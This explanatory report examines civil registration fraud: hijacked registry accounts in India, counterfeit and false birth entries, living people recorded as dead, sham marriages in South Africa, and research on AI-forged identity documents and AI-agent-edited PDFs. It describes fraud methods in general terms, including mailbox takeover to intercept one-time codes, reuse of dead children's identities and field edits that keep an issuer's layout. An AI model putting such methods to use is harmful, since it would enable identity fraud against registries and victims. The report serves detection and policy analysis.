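Jagran's *साइबर सेंधमारी* (2026) set out how the theft probably worked. The system sends a secretary's user name and password to a registered email address. When the secretary logs in, it sends a one-time code to the same address and to a registered mobile phone. The code is meant to stop a thief who has only the password, but a thief who has taken over the mailbox receives both. Investigators had not yet confirmed this account when the newspaper published it on 17 October. A week later Jagran reported that the signs in every case pointed to hijacked email accounts and intercepted codes.

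The thieves at Tofapur issued 498 certificates in 48 hours, an average of one every five to six minutes, all with the secretary's digital signature. The newspaper thought it likely that many people had taken part. Every certificate gave Tofapur as the birthplace, although the people named on them had addresses in 17 states. Of the certificates, 270 were for people from six districts of Uttar Pradesh, 72 for people from Bihar and 53 for people from Jharkhand. The rest were for people from as far away as Karnataka and Assam.

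The Bhopal website could only imitate such a signature, and a scan on the official portal revealed the forgery. In Amroha, the official system produced both the signature and the record. Until the health directorate blacklisted these certificates, a clerk who checked one online would presumably have received a confirmation.

The thieves were careless once they had access to the system. They registered almost 500 births in one village in two days, to people living all over India. A simple daily limit on certificates would have stopped them within hours. A thief who added three births a week, all to local families, could have carried on for much longer.

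Amroha had seen similar thefts before. In 2022 the account of the secretary at Shekhupura was cloned, and the account of a community health centre at Rahra was broken into. Information from that case pointed to people in Agra who sold official logins. Jagran also reported 686 certificates in Siddharthnagar, another district in the state, and a suspected national network that sells stolen logins in WhatsApp and Telegram groups for 5,000 to 10,000 rupees each.

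Police arrested a man from the town of Etah on 30 November and were still looking for a second man, from Delhi. Jagran reported on 2 December that police planned to write to district officials in all 17 states, who would verify the certificates so that the false ones could be invalidated. It put the total for the same five councils at more than 1,600, but did not explain why this was lower than October's figure of 1,820.

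It is still unclear who the people named on the certificates are. They may be invented, or real people who knowingly bought a false birthplace, or real people with no birth record who paid a broker and believed the result was lawful. The directorate planned to ask the districts whether these people live at the addresses given, which should rule out invention in some cases but will not distinguish the two groups of real people. The district disabled the accounts of all 576 councils until the end of the inquiry, so parents of newborns in those villages could not get certificates from their councils.

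### Officials and hospital staff under suspicion

An investigation in the Indian state of West Bengal is larger but has produced fewer results so far. On 23 July 2026 police searched village council and municipal offices in several districts, including those in Suri, Rampurhat and Dubrajpur in Birbhum and in the town of Cooch Behar in the north. They questioned the staff who register births and deaths and took the registers away for examination, IANS's *Police raid multiple locations in Bengal to bust fake birth-death certificate racket* (2026) reported. According to a senior officer, the complaints arose during a special revision of the voter list before the state election, when people alleged that council and municipal staff were helping to issue false certificates so that ineligible people could get onto the list.

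Police said they would look for certificates that staff had issued illegally and for those that staff had issued based on a false document. Officers could tell the two apart only from the supporting papers behind each entry, so they needed the registers and files as well as the certificates.

IANS, an Indian news agency, gave no count of suspect certificates. The political timing is also a reason for caution, because the Bharatiya Janata Party had just taken over the state government and the raids concerned what local offices had done before the election. The allegations may still be true, and West Bengal may have a serious problem, but the raids alone are not enough to establish how large it is.

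In China, only hospitals may issue birth certificates, which children need to attend school and use social services. Biometric Update's *Crackdown on illegal birth certificates in China after hospital revelations* reports that a hospital director in Hubei province was accused in November 2023 of selling certificates online for 60,000 to 90,000 yuan each (about 8,200 to 12,000 US dollars), for use in registering kidnapped and trafficked children under false identities. Similar claims followed about institutions in Guangdong and Guangxi, and the national health regulator sent teams to several provinces.

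Registries find it hard to guard against hospitals that sell their own birth certificates, because they rely on hospitals to confirm births independently of the family. In 2020, China began work on a new certificate that would include biometric information about the child's biological parents, which a trafficker could not easily supply. The government planned to introduce it nationwide by the end of 2021, but its status was unclear when the Hubei allegations became public.

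### What the buyers paid

| Seller | What the money bought | Reported price | Survives a source check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website, Bhopal | Counterfeit certificate | 20 rupees | No |
| Doctor, Mumbai | Counterfeit certificate | 1,700 rupees | No |
| Shops, Mumbai | Counterfeit papers | 2,000–2,500 rupees | No |
| Login sellers, India | Access to an official account | 5,000–10,000 rupees | Yes, until officials discover the theft |
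| Hospital, Hubei | Certificate from an authorised hospital | 60,000–90,000 yuan | Probably |

The Hubei price fits the expectation that a document backed by the proper institution will cost more than a counterfeit, but the price of the stolen logins does not. If the Amroha thieves bought the Tofapur account at the reported rate, each of its 498 certificates cost them between 10 and 20 rupees, about the price of a counterfeit in Bhopal. What they charged their customers is unknown. But access to the register seems to have been cheap enough that a fraudster would not have chosen counterfeits on price alone.

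### How far the cases have got

| Case | Furthest step reported | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubei hospital | Obstetrics department closed, several doctors and nurses banned from practice | November 2023 |
| Sta. Cruz | Charges against four registry employees | March 2025 |
| West Bengal | Searches and seizure of registers | July 2026 |
| Mumbai doctor | Police case | August 2026 |
| Mumbai shops | Four arrests and remand in police custody, one suspect at large | August 2026 |
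| Bhopal passports | Police case against five applicants | September 2026 |
| Hyderabad | Three arrests | November 2026 |
| Amroha | One arrest, one suspect at large | November 2026 |

None of these is a conviction. In India a police case starts with a first information report, which records an allegation and opens an investigation. Police may arrest someone before prosecutors bring a charge. Sta. Cruz is the only case in which investigators reported charges, and administrators imposed the Hubei penalties.

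The facts about the registers are better established than the accusations. Bhopal's corporation looked for five entries and found none, and it is unlikely to be wrong about all five. Amroha's officials can see the certificates in their own system. Courts have yet to weigh the evidence on who the forgers are, whether registry clerks are guilty and whether national networks exist.

### Impostor use

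None of these investigations centred on an impostor using someone else's genuine certificate, partly because of how they started. A query to the registry, a raid on a print shop or a review of late registrations can expose a false paper or a false entry, but an impostor's certificate and the entry behind it are both genuine. US passport staff, who mostly caught impostors in 2000, examined the applicants as well as their papers.

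Bhopal officials described something close to impostor use, saying that brokers misuse the details of people who hold genuine certificates. If a counterfeit copies a real person's entry in full, a clerk who checks the name and date with the registry will find a match. The fraud then works like impostor use even though the paper is forged, and only scanning the certificate's own code or checking the applicant would catch it.

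### Counting only what somebody caught

These reports describe far more false entries than counterfeit certificates. Sta. Cruz, Amroha and Siddharthnagar account for about 4,000 false entries, while Hyderabad police seized 70 counterfeits. Bhopal detects two counterfeits a week, and at that rate it would need more than seventeen years to detect as many certificates as the Amroha thieves issued in three days.

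False entries are not necessarily the more common fraud. They are easier to count than forged certificates, because once investigators learn that an office or account has been used to register false births, they can list everything it issued. No registry has a list of the certificates that the Bhopal website sold, so each one is found only if somebody happens to send it in.

The number of frauds that officials detect depends on how many exist and what share they catch. Suppose a country catches 100 counterfeits and 100 false entries in a year. If it catches one counterfeit in ten and one false entry in a hundred, the true figures are 1,000 counterfeits and 10,000 false entries. If those rates are swapped, the true figures are 10,000 counterfeits and 1,000 false entries. Nobody has measured the detection rates for counterfeits, false entries or impostor use in any of the places described here.

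Rates of detection and reporting are probably low and uneven. Bhopal officials said that genuine certificate holders whose details brokers misuse do not file police complaints, and a buyer who knows that a certificate is false is unlikely to file one either. The Mumbai father complained because he thought he had paid for a real certificate. The false entries found in Amroha were crude and clustered, and a dishonest clerk who added one a month would be harder to detect. The Sta. Cruz entries date from 2018 to 2021 but made news in 2024 and 2025, so a year with many reports may reflect closer scrutiny by police or politicians rather than more fraud.

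Each office also tends to find the kind of fraud its own checks can reveal. Bhopal's registry answers queries and finds counterfeits, the Philippine immigration bureau checks late registrations for false entries, and US passport staff questioned applicants and found impostors. Their tallies give a minimum for each place and show that one compromised office can register more than a thousand false births, but they cannot be used to rank the three frauds by size.

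A passport office could better estimate the number of counterfeits by checking a random sample of the certificates it accepted last year with the registries. Measuring false entries would take more work, because investigators would have to reopen a random sample of late registrations and trace the midwife, priest and school named in them.

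## Fraud in death and marriage registration

A death entry should end the official identity that began with a birth entry. For that to happen, somebody must register the death, the registry must match it to the right birth entry, and the offices that pay pensions, issue passports or manage ID numbers such as Aadhaar must learn of it. If any step fails, an impostor can use the dead person's papers. Fraudsters also register living people as dead. They target marriage registration too, because marrying a citizen can bring a right of residence.

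### Why a death leaves the birth certificate usable

Many deaths in India go unregistered, so the process often fails at the start. In December 2026 the Hindi daily Amar Ujala reported that pensions in the state of Himachal Pradesh had kept arriving in the accounts of 90,000 dead people, and that the government had ordered the payments stopped. Some families may have hidden a death to keep the money, and others may have registered it with an office that never told the pension department.

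In England and Wales, deaths were hard to match to births because nothing linked the two registers, as Melanie Johnson, the Treasury minister responsible for registration, told Parliament in March 2000 (Hansard, 2000). Registrars recorded a death where it happened, which might be far from the birthplace or in another country. Johnson compared the register to a newspaper archive, in which an old announcement stays as printed. Anyone who could identify a birth entry and pay the fee could buy the birth certificate.

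Computers had matched births from 1993 onward to later deaths, but the birth entries of most living people existed only on paper or microfilm. Officials would have had to match 420,000 deaths in infancy and childhood among people born between about 1960 and 1982 alone.

### Birth certificates of dead children

The identity of a child who died in infancy is useful to an impostor because the birth certificate is genuine, the child never applied for a passport or a job, and the impostor can choose a child born at about the same time as himself. The British call this kind of impersonation "Day of the Jackal" fraud, after Frederick Forsyth's novel about an assassin who gets a passport this way.

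The government knew for decades that people were applying for passports in dead people's names. Hansard (1978) records a minister saying that no further practical safeguards seemed possible because there was no central record of deaths. According to Hansard (1995), the authorities counted roughly 1,000 fraudulent passport applications a year between 1990 and 1994 but had no separate figure for those in dead people's names.

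The debate in 2000 followed a television programme whose reporters posed as people smugglers and answered an advertisement offering genuine British passports for $17,500. The seller supplied one in the name of a boy who had died at eleven weeks. The boy's uncle found out from the programme and went to his member of parliament.

Later court cases give some idea of how many identities one group can steal. Blunden (2007), in *Couple's £1m 'Day of Jackal' con*, described a London couple who used the identities of at least 23 children, all dead between 1969 and 1975, in a £1 million benefit fraud. *Gang stole names of dead babies to use in bank scam* (2010) covers three people who took 44 identities in 18 months and opened 100 bank accounts. They chose people who would have been about their own age and ordered the birth certificates online. They went to prison. London's Metropolitan Police used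 the same method to create aliases for undercover officers in protest groups. Statewatch's *UK police spies stole identities of dead children*, quoting a Guardian investigation, gives an estimate of 80 children over three decades.

By 2002 the passport service was checking the death records of under-18s in England and Wales, according to Hansard (2002). As the minister described it, the check left out adult deaths and deaths in Scotland or abroad. It also protected only passports, whereas the gang in the 2010 case went to banks.

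Relatives who might object seldom find out. Alfie Jones, whose brother died as a baby, did find out that the conman John Darwin had used his family's name. In The Sunday Post's *Brother of dead baby calls for birth certificate stamps*, Jones asked for birth certificates in such cases to be stamped.

### Living people recorded as dead

The best-known victim of a false death record is Lal Bihari, a farmer from the Azamgarh district of Uttar Pradesh in India. He told DW that his uncle's family bribed officials in 1976 to record him as dead in the land revenue records. The uncle then took the land Bihari should have inherited from his father. An accurate death register would not have prevented this, because a different office kept the land records.

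Bihari told the NZ Herald that it took him 18 years, until 1994, to prove he was alive. Dawn's *'Dead' fight for life in UP* (2006) gives 16 years. He stood for election to draw attention to his case and founded the Mritak Sangh, or association of dead people.

Estimates of how many others share his position differ enormously:

| Source of the figure | People wrongly recorded as dead |
| --- | --- |
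| High Court judge, Uttar Pradesh, 2000 | Dozens, perhaps hundreds |
| Dawn, 2006 | An estimated 40,000 in the state |
| The association, according to Outlook India | Possibly tens of thousands in India |

The judge's figure comes from a New York Times report quoted in Now I Know's *Dead People, Supporting Each Other*. He ordered the state to advertise for people in this position and restore them to the records. The larger numbers are much less reliable because the association has no roster of members, according to Open's *The Living Dead*, which describes a visit to the association's head office in Bihari's house. The practice certainly exists, but nobody seems to have counted the victims.

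Victims can go years without knowing that they have been declared dead. Outlook India's *In UP's Azamgarh, 'Living Dead' Have A Long Legal Battle To Fight* reports that a man named Baijnath found out in 2015, when two people tried to sell half an acre of land. Victims may then struggle to correct the record. According to The National's *Left for 'dead' in India land grab*, Ramjanam Mauriya, aged 65, spent two years taking stacks of documents to the magistrate's office after his brother had him declared dead. Even when a victim appears in person, the clerk still has to decide whether they are the person in the record, and the relatives who hold the land have a strong motive to deny it. Many victims are also poor or, like Bihari, unable to read their own case files.

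Clerical mistakes do similar harm. Sahoo (2026), in *Declared Dead In Official Records, Ganjam Woman Loses Pension For Eight Months*, reported that Mandodari Sahu, of Odisha, lost her pension when officials mistakenly recorded her as dead. In Madhya Pradesh, an office issued a death certificate for a living villager, who then went five months without government benefits, according to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia, which blamed carelessness. A victim who reports a false death record to a pension office may not know whether a relative committed fraud or a clerk made a mistake.

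### Deaths invented for insurance

In January 2026 a South African court sentenced a woman named Pieterson to five years in prison for recording living people as dead. She had worked in Calvinia for the Department of Home Affairs, which runs the country's population register. The Star (2026) reported that between February 2019 and September 2022 she took out funeral insurance on other people, named herself as the beneficiary and then issued false notices of death. Four insurers lost 334,634 rand. SAnews, the government's news agency, reported that she used the ID numbers of the department's clients.

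Pieterson controlled both the claim and the evidence for it, so a source check would have confirmed the deaths. The people she had falsely recorded as dead were the ones with a reason to complain, and police said the entries disrupted their daily lives.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *23 Defendants Charged With Participating in $26 Million Life Insurance Fraud Scheme* (June 2022) describes an alleged fraud in Chicago that needed no help from a registry employee. Prosecutors accuse 23 people of cheating ten insurers over nine years. The defendants allegedly bought policies in various names and paid the premiums for two years, after which an insurer has less freedom to contest a claim. They then allegedly presented another person's body as that of the insured, lied to emergency crews, medical staff, funeral homes and cemeteries, and obtained false death certificates. These allegations come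 from an indictment and are not court findings.

If the account is right, a doctor could have examined a real body and certified the true cause of death under the wrong name, because the name usually comes from whoever is with the body. The scheme could also have left the person who really died without a death entry, allowing others to use that person's identity.

### Marriages without a spouse's knowledge

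In South Africa, the couple and two witnesses sign the marriage register in front of a marriage officer. According to the home affairs minister's parliamentary reply (People's Assembly, 2011), officials also verify the couple's fingerprints, and a foreign spouse must bring a letter showing that he or she is free to marry.

A dishonest marriage officer can register a woman's marriage in her absence, so a fraudster needs little more than her identity document. An honest officer would see that she was not there. The South African Government's *Home Affairs arrest corrupt officials* (2007) blamed syndicates that worked with officials, religious leaders and marriage officers.

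The government calls several different things "fake marriages". Aaron Motsoaledi, then home affairs minister, separated them in a later reply that People's Assembly published:

| What happened | In the population register? | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official sold a certificate for a marriage that never took place | No | The department annuls it |
| Somebody used a stolen ID to marry its owner to a stranger | Yes | The department annuls it on proof of the theft |
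| A couple married for money and residence papers | Yes | The couple must divorce in court |

Motsoaledi said that corrupt officials keep invented marriages out of the register because entering them would require the officials' own fingerprints. According to the 2011 reply, employees had previously entered marriages under false or cancelled user names. Fingerprint logins prevent the kind of theft that worked in Amroha, but they do less to stop an employee who is willing to make a false entry under her own name.

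### South Africa's campaign to check

In August 2004 the department asked women across the country to check whether they were married. Mail & Guardian's *Dozens of women discover unknown 'husbands'* (2004) reported that more than 40 of the first 2,000 or so women to check had husbands they did not know about. By 18 August the total was 118, according to Mail & Guardian's *More than 100 women discover unknown 'husbands'* (2004). Women who already suspected something were probably the most likely to check, so the early rate of about one in fifty may be higher than the rate among all women.

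According to the Western Cape Government's *Check your marital status*, anyone can now text the letter M and an ID number to learn whether the department lists them as married, or the letter L to learn whether it lists them as alive. People like Pieterson's victims could use the L service to find out that they are listed as dead before an insurer or employer turns them away, if they think to check.

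The department's later figures count different things:

| Period | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| April 2007 to March 2008 | 1,562 marriages to foreigners annulled |
| April 2010 to March 2011 | 808 marriages to foreigners annulled |
| April 2018 to June 2019 | 2,132 complaints, 1,160 marriages removed |
| January to November 2023 | 1,614 fraudulent marriages found, 1,102 removed |

Motsoaledi at first presented the 2018–19 complaints as fraudulent marriages. Africa Check's *Over 2,000 phoney marriages reported in South Africa* found that 646 of them were marriages of convenience, which are legally valid, and that 326 were still under investigation.

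The department says that interviews before the wedding and a new marriage form with a photograph and thumbprint have reduced the problem, but its own figures don't clearly support this. It annulled about 67 marriages a month in 2010/11 and removed about 77 a month in 2018–19 and 100 a month in 2023. These rates are weak evidence about current fraud either way, because a removal can come years after the wedding. *Woman unknowingly registered in fake marriage* (de Ridder) describes a 59-year-old woman who visited a Home Affairs office on other business and learned that she was recorded as married. Somebody had registered the marriage in Johannesburg in January 2017. Police charged a 39-year-old man with fraud.

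A marriage can also be wrongly registered through a court order. The Star reported in October 2025 that a man had obtained an order in 2014, without his partner's knowledge, requiring Home Affairs to register their customary marriage. A second judge found that the court had granted the order in error and told the department to remove the marriage.

### Marriages for residence rights

When both spouses agree to marry for residence papers, every signature is genuine and the entry is true, because the marriage did take place. The deception is about their reasons for marrying, and neither has a motive to report it, so immigration officers have to look for it themselves. Couples must attend an interview with an officer about their relationship at least two weeks before the ceremony.

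Some spouses complain later, when they want to be single again. Motsoaledi said that these spouses expect the department to cancel the marriage as a fake, but that investigators find their real fingerprints and photographs on the forms and tell them to go to the divorce court.

Poverty makes it harder to distinguish consent from theft. *Fraudulent marriage certificates, residency permits sold for R500* (Manyane, 2026) reports findings by the Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body. In one case, a friend told a woman that a foreigner would pay her to marry him. He took her ID into a court building, had her sign papers she did not understand and gave her 400 rand. Investigators later showed her a notarised partnership agreement from December 2003 that she said she knew nothing about. She went along with the arrangement but may not have agreed to what she signed.

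Press counts of marriages of convenience need careful reading. The headline of Ngema (2026), in *Immigration fraud*, gives 813 such marriages under investigation in KwaZulu-Natal province, but the official quoted in the article said that his office had finalised 813 cases in a quarter, and mentioned marriages of convenience as one example of what it investigates.

A foreign spouse may also already be married in their home country. At a February 2026 hearing on a new marriage law, residents of Limpopo province asked for enough time before a wedding to verify the letters that foreigners bring to show they are single, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Lenyenye residents call tighter regulation marriages between South African citizens* (2026). These letters are among the easier papers to falsify because South African officials cannot check them against their own register.

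### Who signs and who complains

| | Who must sign or attest | Easiest to obtain falsely | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth | A parent, and a hospital, midwife or witness | A witness's statement in a late registration | Investigators reviewing an office's entries |
| Death | A relative, and a doctor or coroner for the cause | A relative's statement of who has died, or that anyone has | The "dead" person, or an insurer |
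| Marriage | Both spouses, two witnesses and a marriage officer | The witnesses' signatures | The spouse who never consented |

The column on the easiest signature is a judgement based on reported cases, since no one has tested registrars with false applicants. In the Azamgarh, Calvinia and South African syndicate cases, the fraud depended on a bribed official, which made the other signatures a formality.

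A false birth entry creates an identity that belongs to nobody else, so nobody loses a pension or discovers an unknown marriage because of it. A false death entry, or a marriage registered without a spouse's knowledge, attaches to a real person, who will eventually apply to an office for something and be refused because of the record. Such frauds should therefore come to light more often than false births, though perhaps only after years. They are no more likely to be discovered when the victim is a dead child, or when both spouses were paid or otherwise gained from the marriage.

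### Getting a false entry removed

A South African who finds they are registered as married to a stranger swears an affidavit at a police station and sends it to Home Affairs with a copy of their ID. In 2004 the department promised to remove such marriages free of charge and without a court case, but it does so only if the evidence proves the fraud "without doubt", according to a ministerial reply on People's Assembly. *Hefty sentence fake marriages*, in the government newspaper Vuk'uzenzele, said instead that only the High Court could annul the marriage, at high cost to the victim. It also warned that being listed as married can limit a person's eligibility for welfare grants.

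Even uncontested changes are slow. The department is supposed to record a divorce within three months, but many people wait more than a year, according to GroundUp's *How can I get Home Affairs to change my marital status?*. Only a court can force it to act sooner, and going to court usually means paying lawyers.

Registries have some reason to be careful about correcting entries, especially for deaths, because an impostor using a dead person's papers could also claim that the death entry was a mistake. South African investigators can compare fingerprints with the original record, which mostly settles whether the claimant is the person recorded as dead. An office with no such record has to choose between the word of the claimant and that of the relatives who reported the death.

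## What AI tools can forge

The frauds described so far needed only ordinary means, such as a print shop, a stolen password, a bribed official or a relative willing to lie. Generative AI adds new ways to make the papers, but people use the phrase "AI forgery" for four different things:

- A model generates the whole image of a document.
- A model changes part of a genuine image, such as the name or the portrait, and leaves the rest.
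- An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with other software, edits a native PDF. This is the file that the issuer's own computer produced, which contains real text instead of a picture of a page.
- Ordinary software fills in a template that a person drew beforehand, and the seller advertises the result as AI.

A filled template counts as an AI-made document only if a generative model supplied part of it, such as the portrait. Forgery methods also leave different traces. A wholly generated image contains nothing from a real document, while an edited PDF keeps almost everything the issuer put in it.

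### Tests on identity cards

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested image models on identity documents and inspected the results as a forensic examiner would. Vinogradov used publicly available models without extra training because a forger with little skill would do the same. The work was part of graduate studies at IU International University of Applied Sciences.

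When the models had to generate a whole document, the results were unconvincing. Much of the text was unreadable, and the hands holding the cards had malformed fingers. The documents looked too clean to have spent years in a wallet. Some models also took the subject too literally and put bears on Californian driving licences.

Vinogradov then gave ten models a clean image of a document and had them place it in an everyday scene, as if someone had photographed it on a table. The models were supposed to leave the document unchanged, but they redrew it. Security patterns lost their fine relief, letters changed shape, and new symbols appeared. Some documents came out the wrong size for a plastic card.

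Replacing a portrait damaged the area around it. On real identity documents, whose images Vinogradov could not reproduce for privacy reasons, the models smoothed away the security pattern behind the photograph and garbled the microtext, lettering too small to read without magnification. The new portraits also had the wrong texture. Portraits on genuine cards may be laser-engraved or printed in irregular dots of ink, but the models' versions looked more like ordinary digital photographs with an even, artificial grain.

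In the text test, the models had to add a few short lines in the style of those already on the card. Quality varied greatly between models. Fonts, spacing and colours often did not match, and some genuine text nearby became unreadable.

Vinogradov concluded that the models can imitate a document's layout and colours but lose the fine marks of printing and manufacture, so the risk of AI forgeries that would pass a forensic examination "may be overestimated".

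That conclusion rests on one expert's judgement. Vinogradov picked examples to illustrate the faults, gave no success rates and knew that every image came from a model. A skilled examiner can evidently find these faults when looking for them, but the tests did not measure how often a busy clerk would. The ten models also differed greatly in age. Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022, whereas Google's Nano Banana Pro was only a few months old.

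### Errors in Chinese, Bengali and Tamil

Six months later, Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) took a more alarming view in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*. They reviewed 53 publications on forged identity documents and ran their own tests. They judge that forgery has undergone a "fundamental capability shift", because it now takes little of the editing skill and design knowledge it once required. Models can recover a card's blank layout from a published sample, so a forger may not need a genuine card. They think this matters most for plain plastic cards without holograms or special inks, because a forger has few features to reproduce.

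Researchers also found that AI models often get non-Latin scripts wrong. In 200 attempts, they had models write new text into the fields of identity cards in English, Chinese or Bengali. The lettering was right in 98 per cent of the English fields, 12 per cent of the Chinese ones and 6 per cent of the Bengali ones. Tamil letters were also malformed. In one Chinese example, the name 诸葛清雅 became 诺昔请姨, four different characters with similar shapes. Somebody who reads Chinese would notice immediately, but a passport officer in another country might not.

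Das and colleagues give one rate for each script, not for each model, so individual models could differ widely. The weakness affects only images in which a model draws the letters. Software that fills in a template or edits a PDF normally sets its text in a font and should not invent characters. A registrar in Kolkata who relied on odd Bengali lettering to detect forgeries would miss those made with such software.

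### Close examination and a quick look

Vinogradov agrees with Das and colleagues on most of the facts but calls the threat limited, while they rate the impact of wholly generated documents as critical. Vinogradov accepts that people with minimal expertise can now imitate the general appearance of an identity document. That change worries Das and colleagues, but they also describe mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and badly restored backgrounds in many AI edits.

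Much of the difference comes from the kind of check each has in mind. Vinogradov asks whether an image has the texture of a manufactured card, while Das and colleagues give more weight to cases where an applicant uploads a picture and nobody handles a card.

Whether fine print can help expose a forgery depends partly on the quality of the photograph. If a card 86 millimetres wide fills a picture 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers a little under 0.09 millimetres, so microtext 0.2 millimetres high is only two or three pixels tall. It would be unreadable even in a photograph of a genuine card, so its absence would prove nothing. Vinogradov acknowledges that blur, compression and poor light make the problem worse. The suggested remedies include requiring higher resolution and asking for a short video in which the applicant tilts the document, so that a hologram has to change as a real one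 would.

Vinogradov treats missing print texture as the best evidence of forgery. Das and colleagues disagree, arguing that an uploaded forgery may never have had a physical surface, so software that looks for paper, reflections or traces of printing has little to detect. They would instead have software check whether the fields agree with each other and fit the official layout. An office that requires sharp images can look for missing print texture, but one that accepts whatever applicants send has to rely mostly on checking the fields and layout.

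### Newer image generators

*IDSPACE* (2026), a paper on a tool that produces sample documents for testing identity checks, compares two OpenAI models on one identity card. GPT-4o copied parts of the background but lost some of the card's structure. GPT-Image-1 did clearly better and changed all the personal details. Both models got the size and style of the lettering wrong, and their images had different dimensions from the original. These results may soon be out of date.

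Newer models from OpenAI and Google, such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, render text much better than early generators did, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026). Garbled lettering, one of the most obvious faults in Vinogradov's images, is therefore becoming a less useful clue. Models may also get better at rendering Chinese and Bengali, so a registry should not assume that the error rates from mid-2026 will last.

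Editing may have improved too. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) examines fake documents made with several recent models, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Some were generated whole and others were edited from images of real documents. The paper describes the edited images as keeping the original layout, paper texture, background and camera flaws, with changes only to the sensitive content. In Vinogradov's tests, by contrast, changing one portrait altered the texture of the entire card. If newer models do confine their changes to one field, examiners have lost a useful sign of forgery.

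Both datasets are for testing detection software on many kinds of document. They are weak evidence about whether a newer model could reproduce microtext or an engraved portrait well enough to pass Vinogradov's close examination.

### PDFs that keep the issuer's design

An agent that edits a native PDF avoids most of the faults Vinogradov found, because it rewrites some of the text without redrawing the page. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 genuine files, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms, that 12 banks, employers and other firms had issued to one of the researchers. AI agents replaced the holder's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants.

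This produced 134 forged files instead of the full 141 because some edits failed. The forgeries kept the issuers' fonts and layouts, and every amount, date and balance stayed the same. Three experienced loan reviewers looked through them, and none pointed to a visual flaw caused by an edit.

The faults were in the information the documents contained. An account number in a statement's summary might differ from the one further down, or an applicant's taxpayer number might change from one form to the next. Some payslips still had the original holder's name in the PDF's bookmarks. Ren and colleagues knew about the mismatched numbers and left them in, so they did not test a fully consistent set of papers. Their company, Scam.ai, develops fraud detection products and has a commercial interest in the finding. It will not release the forged files, which makes the result harder for others to check.

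Online doctors' services in France issue sick-leave certificates as PDFs, which anyone can alter with free online editors, according to *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026). The paper proposes checking whether a file is built the way its supposed issuer normally builds one. This is harder with a standard official form because many different programs can produce it or fill it in. The same would be true of a national birth notification form that every hospital completes on its own computers.

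### OnlyFake

OnlyFake is the best-known business selling "AI" identity documents. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes it as a website that sold pictures of such documents from about 2021 to 2024. Customers could order driving licences from all fifty states, US passports, Social Security cards and the passports of about 56 other countries. The announcement does not mention birth certificates.

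Customers chose whether the picture should look like a scan or like a photograph of a document lying on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency and could buy up to 1,000 pictures at a time. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let new customers prove their identity by uploading an image, so the buyers did not need a document that would survive inspection by hand.

Romania extradited the site's operator, a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko, to the United States in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identity document fraud, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Citing court papers it had obtained, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti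 (2026) reported that prosecutors dropped six other counts and that the judge ordered his removal to Ukraine.

Prosecutors say the site produced at least 10,000 documents. The true number may be much higher, because at the usual price of $15, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000, an eighth of the sum Nazarenko forfeited.

It is less clear how much of this was made with AI. The site advertised "neural networks", and Das and colleagues call all 10,000 documents AI-generated. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI, although RIA Novosti wrote that US investigators say the site used it. In January 2026 Vinogradov suspected that OnlyFake relied mainly on templates and used AI, if at all, for portraits, signatures or backgrounds. Vinogradov had also looked at samples from a rival, VerifTools, and found a fixed set of templates, a few backgrounds and traces of standard image-editing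 software.

Nazarenko's later account largely supports this suspicion. Cox (2026) reports in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* that Nazarenko began by editing scans by hand in Photoshop and could spend a week on one good forgery. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI only when it became widely available. A forger has reason to stress his own craftsmanship, but his story fits what Vinogradov saw from outside. On this evidence, not all of the output was AI-generated.

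The large increase in output seems to have come from the templates and the website, which replaced days of work with an order form. The Bhopal certificate website could have worked the same way, and officials described nothing about it that would require a generative model.

### Papers without security features

Vinogradov's reassuring finding depends on features that make identity cards hard to copy, such as engraved portraits, microtext, patterned backgrounds and holograms. The supporting papers that registrars accept have few of these. A hospital notice may be a printed form with a signature and a stamp, and an affidavit is a sworn and signed page of text. Old birth certificates are often no better protected, since some US registries were still issuing them without security paper in 1988.

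The table applies the card test results to documents that a registrar or passport clerk might see. This is a judgement based on what each document usually contains. Vinogradov and Das and colleagues tested identity documents, and Ren and colleagues tested financial files, so none of them measured how well AI forges a birth notification or an affidavit.

| Paper | Usual protection | Faults from the card tests that could still show | Record that could contradict it |
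| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital notice | Signature, stamp | Wrong font, garbled small print | The hospital's own copy |
| Affidavit | Signature, sometimes an official's stamp | Very few, since the page is plain text | The witness, or the official who took the oath |
| School record | Letterhead, principal's stamp | Garbled lettering in the stamp | The school's admission register |
| Old certificate | Seal, sometimes security paper | Smoothed pattern, if the paper had one | The register entry |
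| Recent certificate on security paper | Watermark, hologram, raised ink | Most of them, on close examination of the original | The register entry |

A hospital notice resembles the financial PDFs in the study by Ren and colleagues more than it resembles a passport. The PDFs are pages of text and numbers in a familiar design, without a hologram or an engraved portrait, and their appearance gave no sign of forgery. A model that edits a photograph of a genuine old certificate can change the birthplace and keep the folds, stains and faded ink, which might reassure a clerk.

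Requiring the original paper still gives a registrar some protection. An image model produces only a picture, which has to be printed. The printed page will lack the dent of a pen or the raised edge of a seal, and any stamp will be in printer ink. Checking for pen dents, seals and stamp ink helps only if the genuine document would have them, and an office that accepts photocopies, scans or uploads cannot make these checks.

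Forging the school stamps that police seized in Mumbai did not require AI. Plain paper documents were already easy to forge, so better image models probably matter less for them than for well-protected cards. AI tools mostly remove the need for skill and for knowledge of the language. They could have helped with both in the Malaysian football case, where a forger put an English birthplace into a Spanish certificate.

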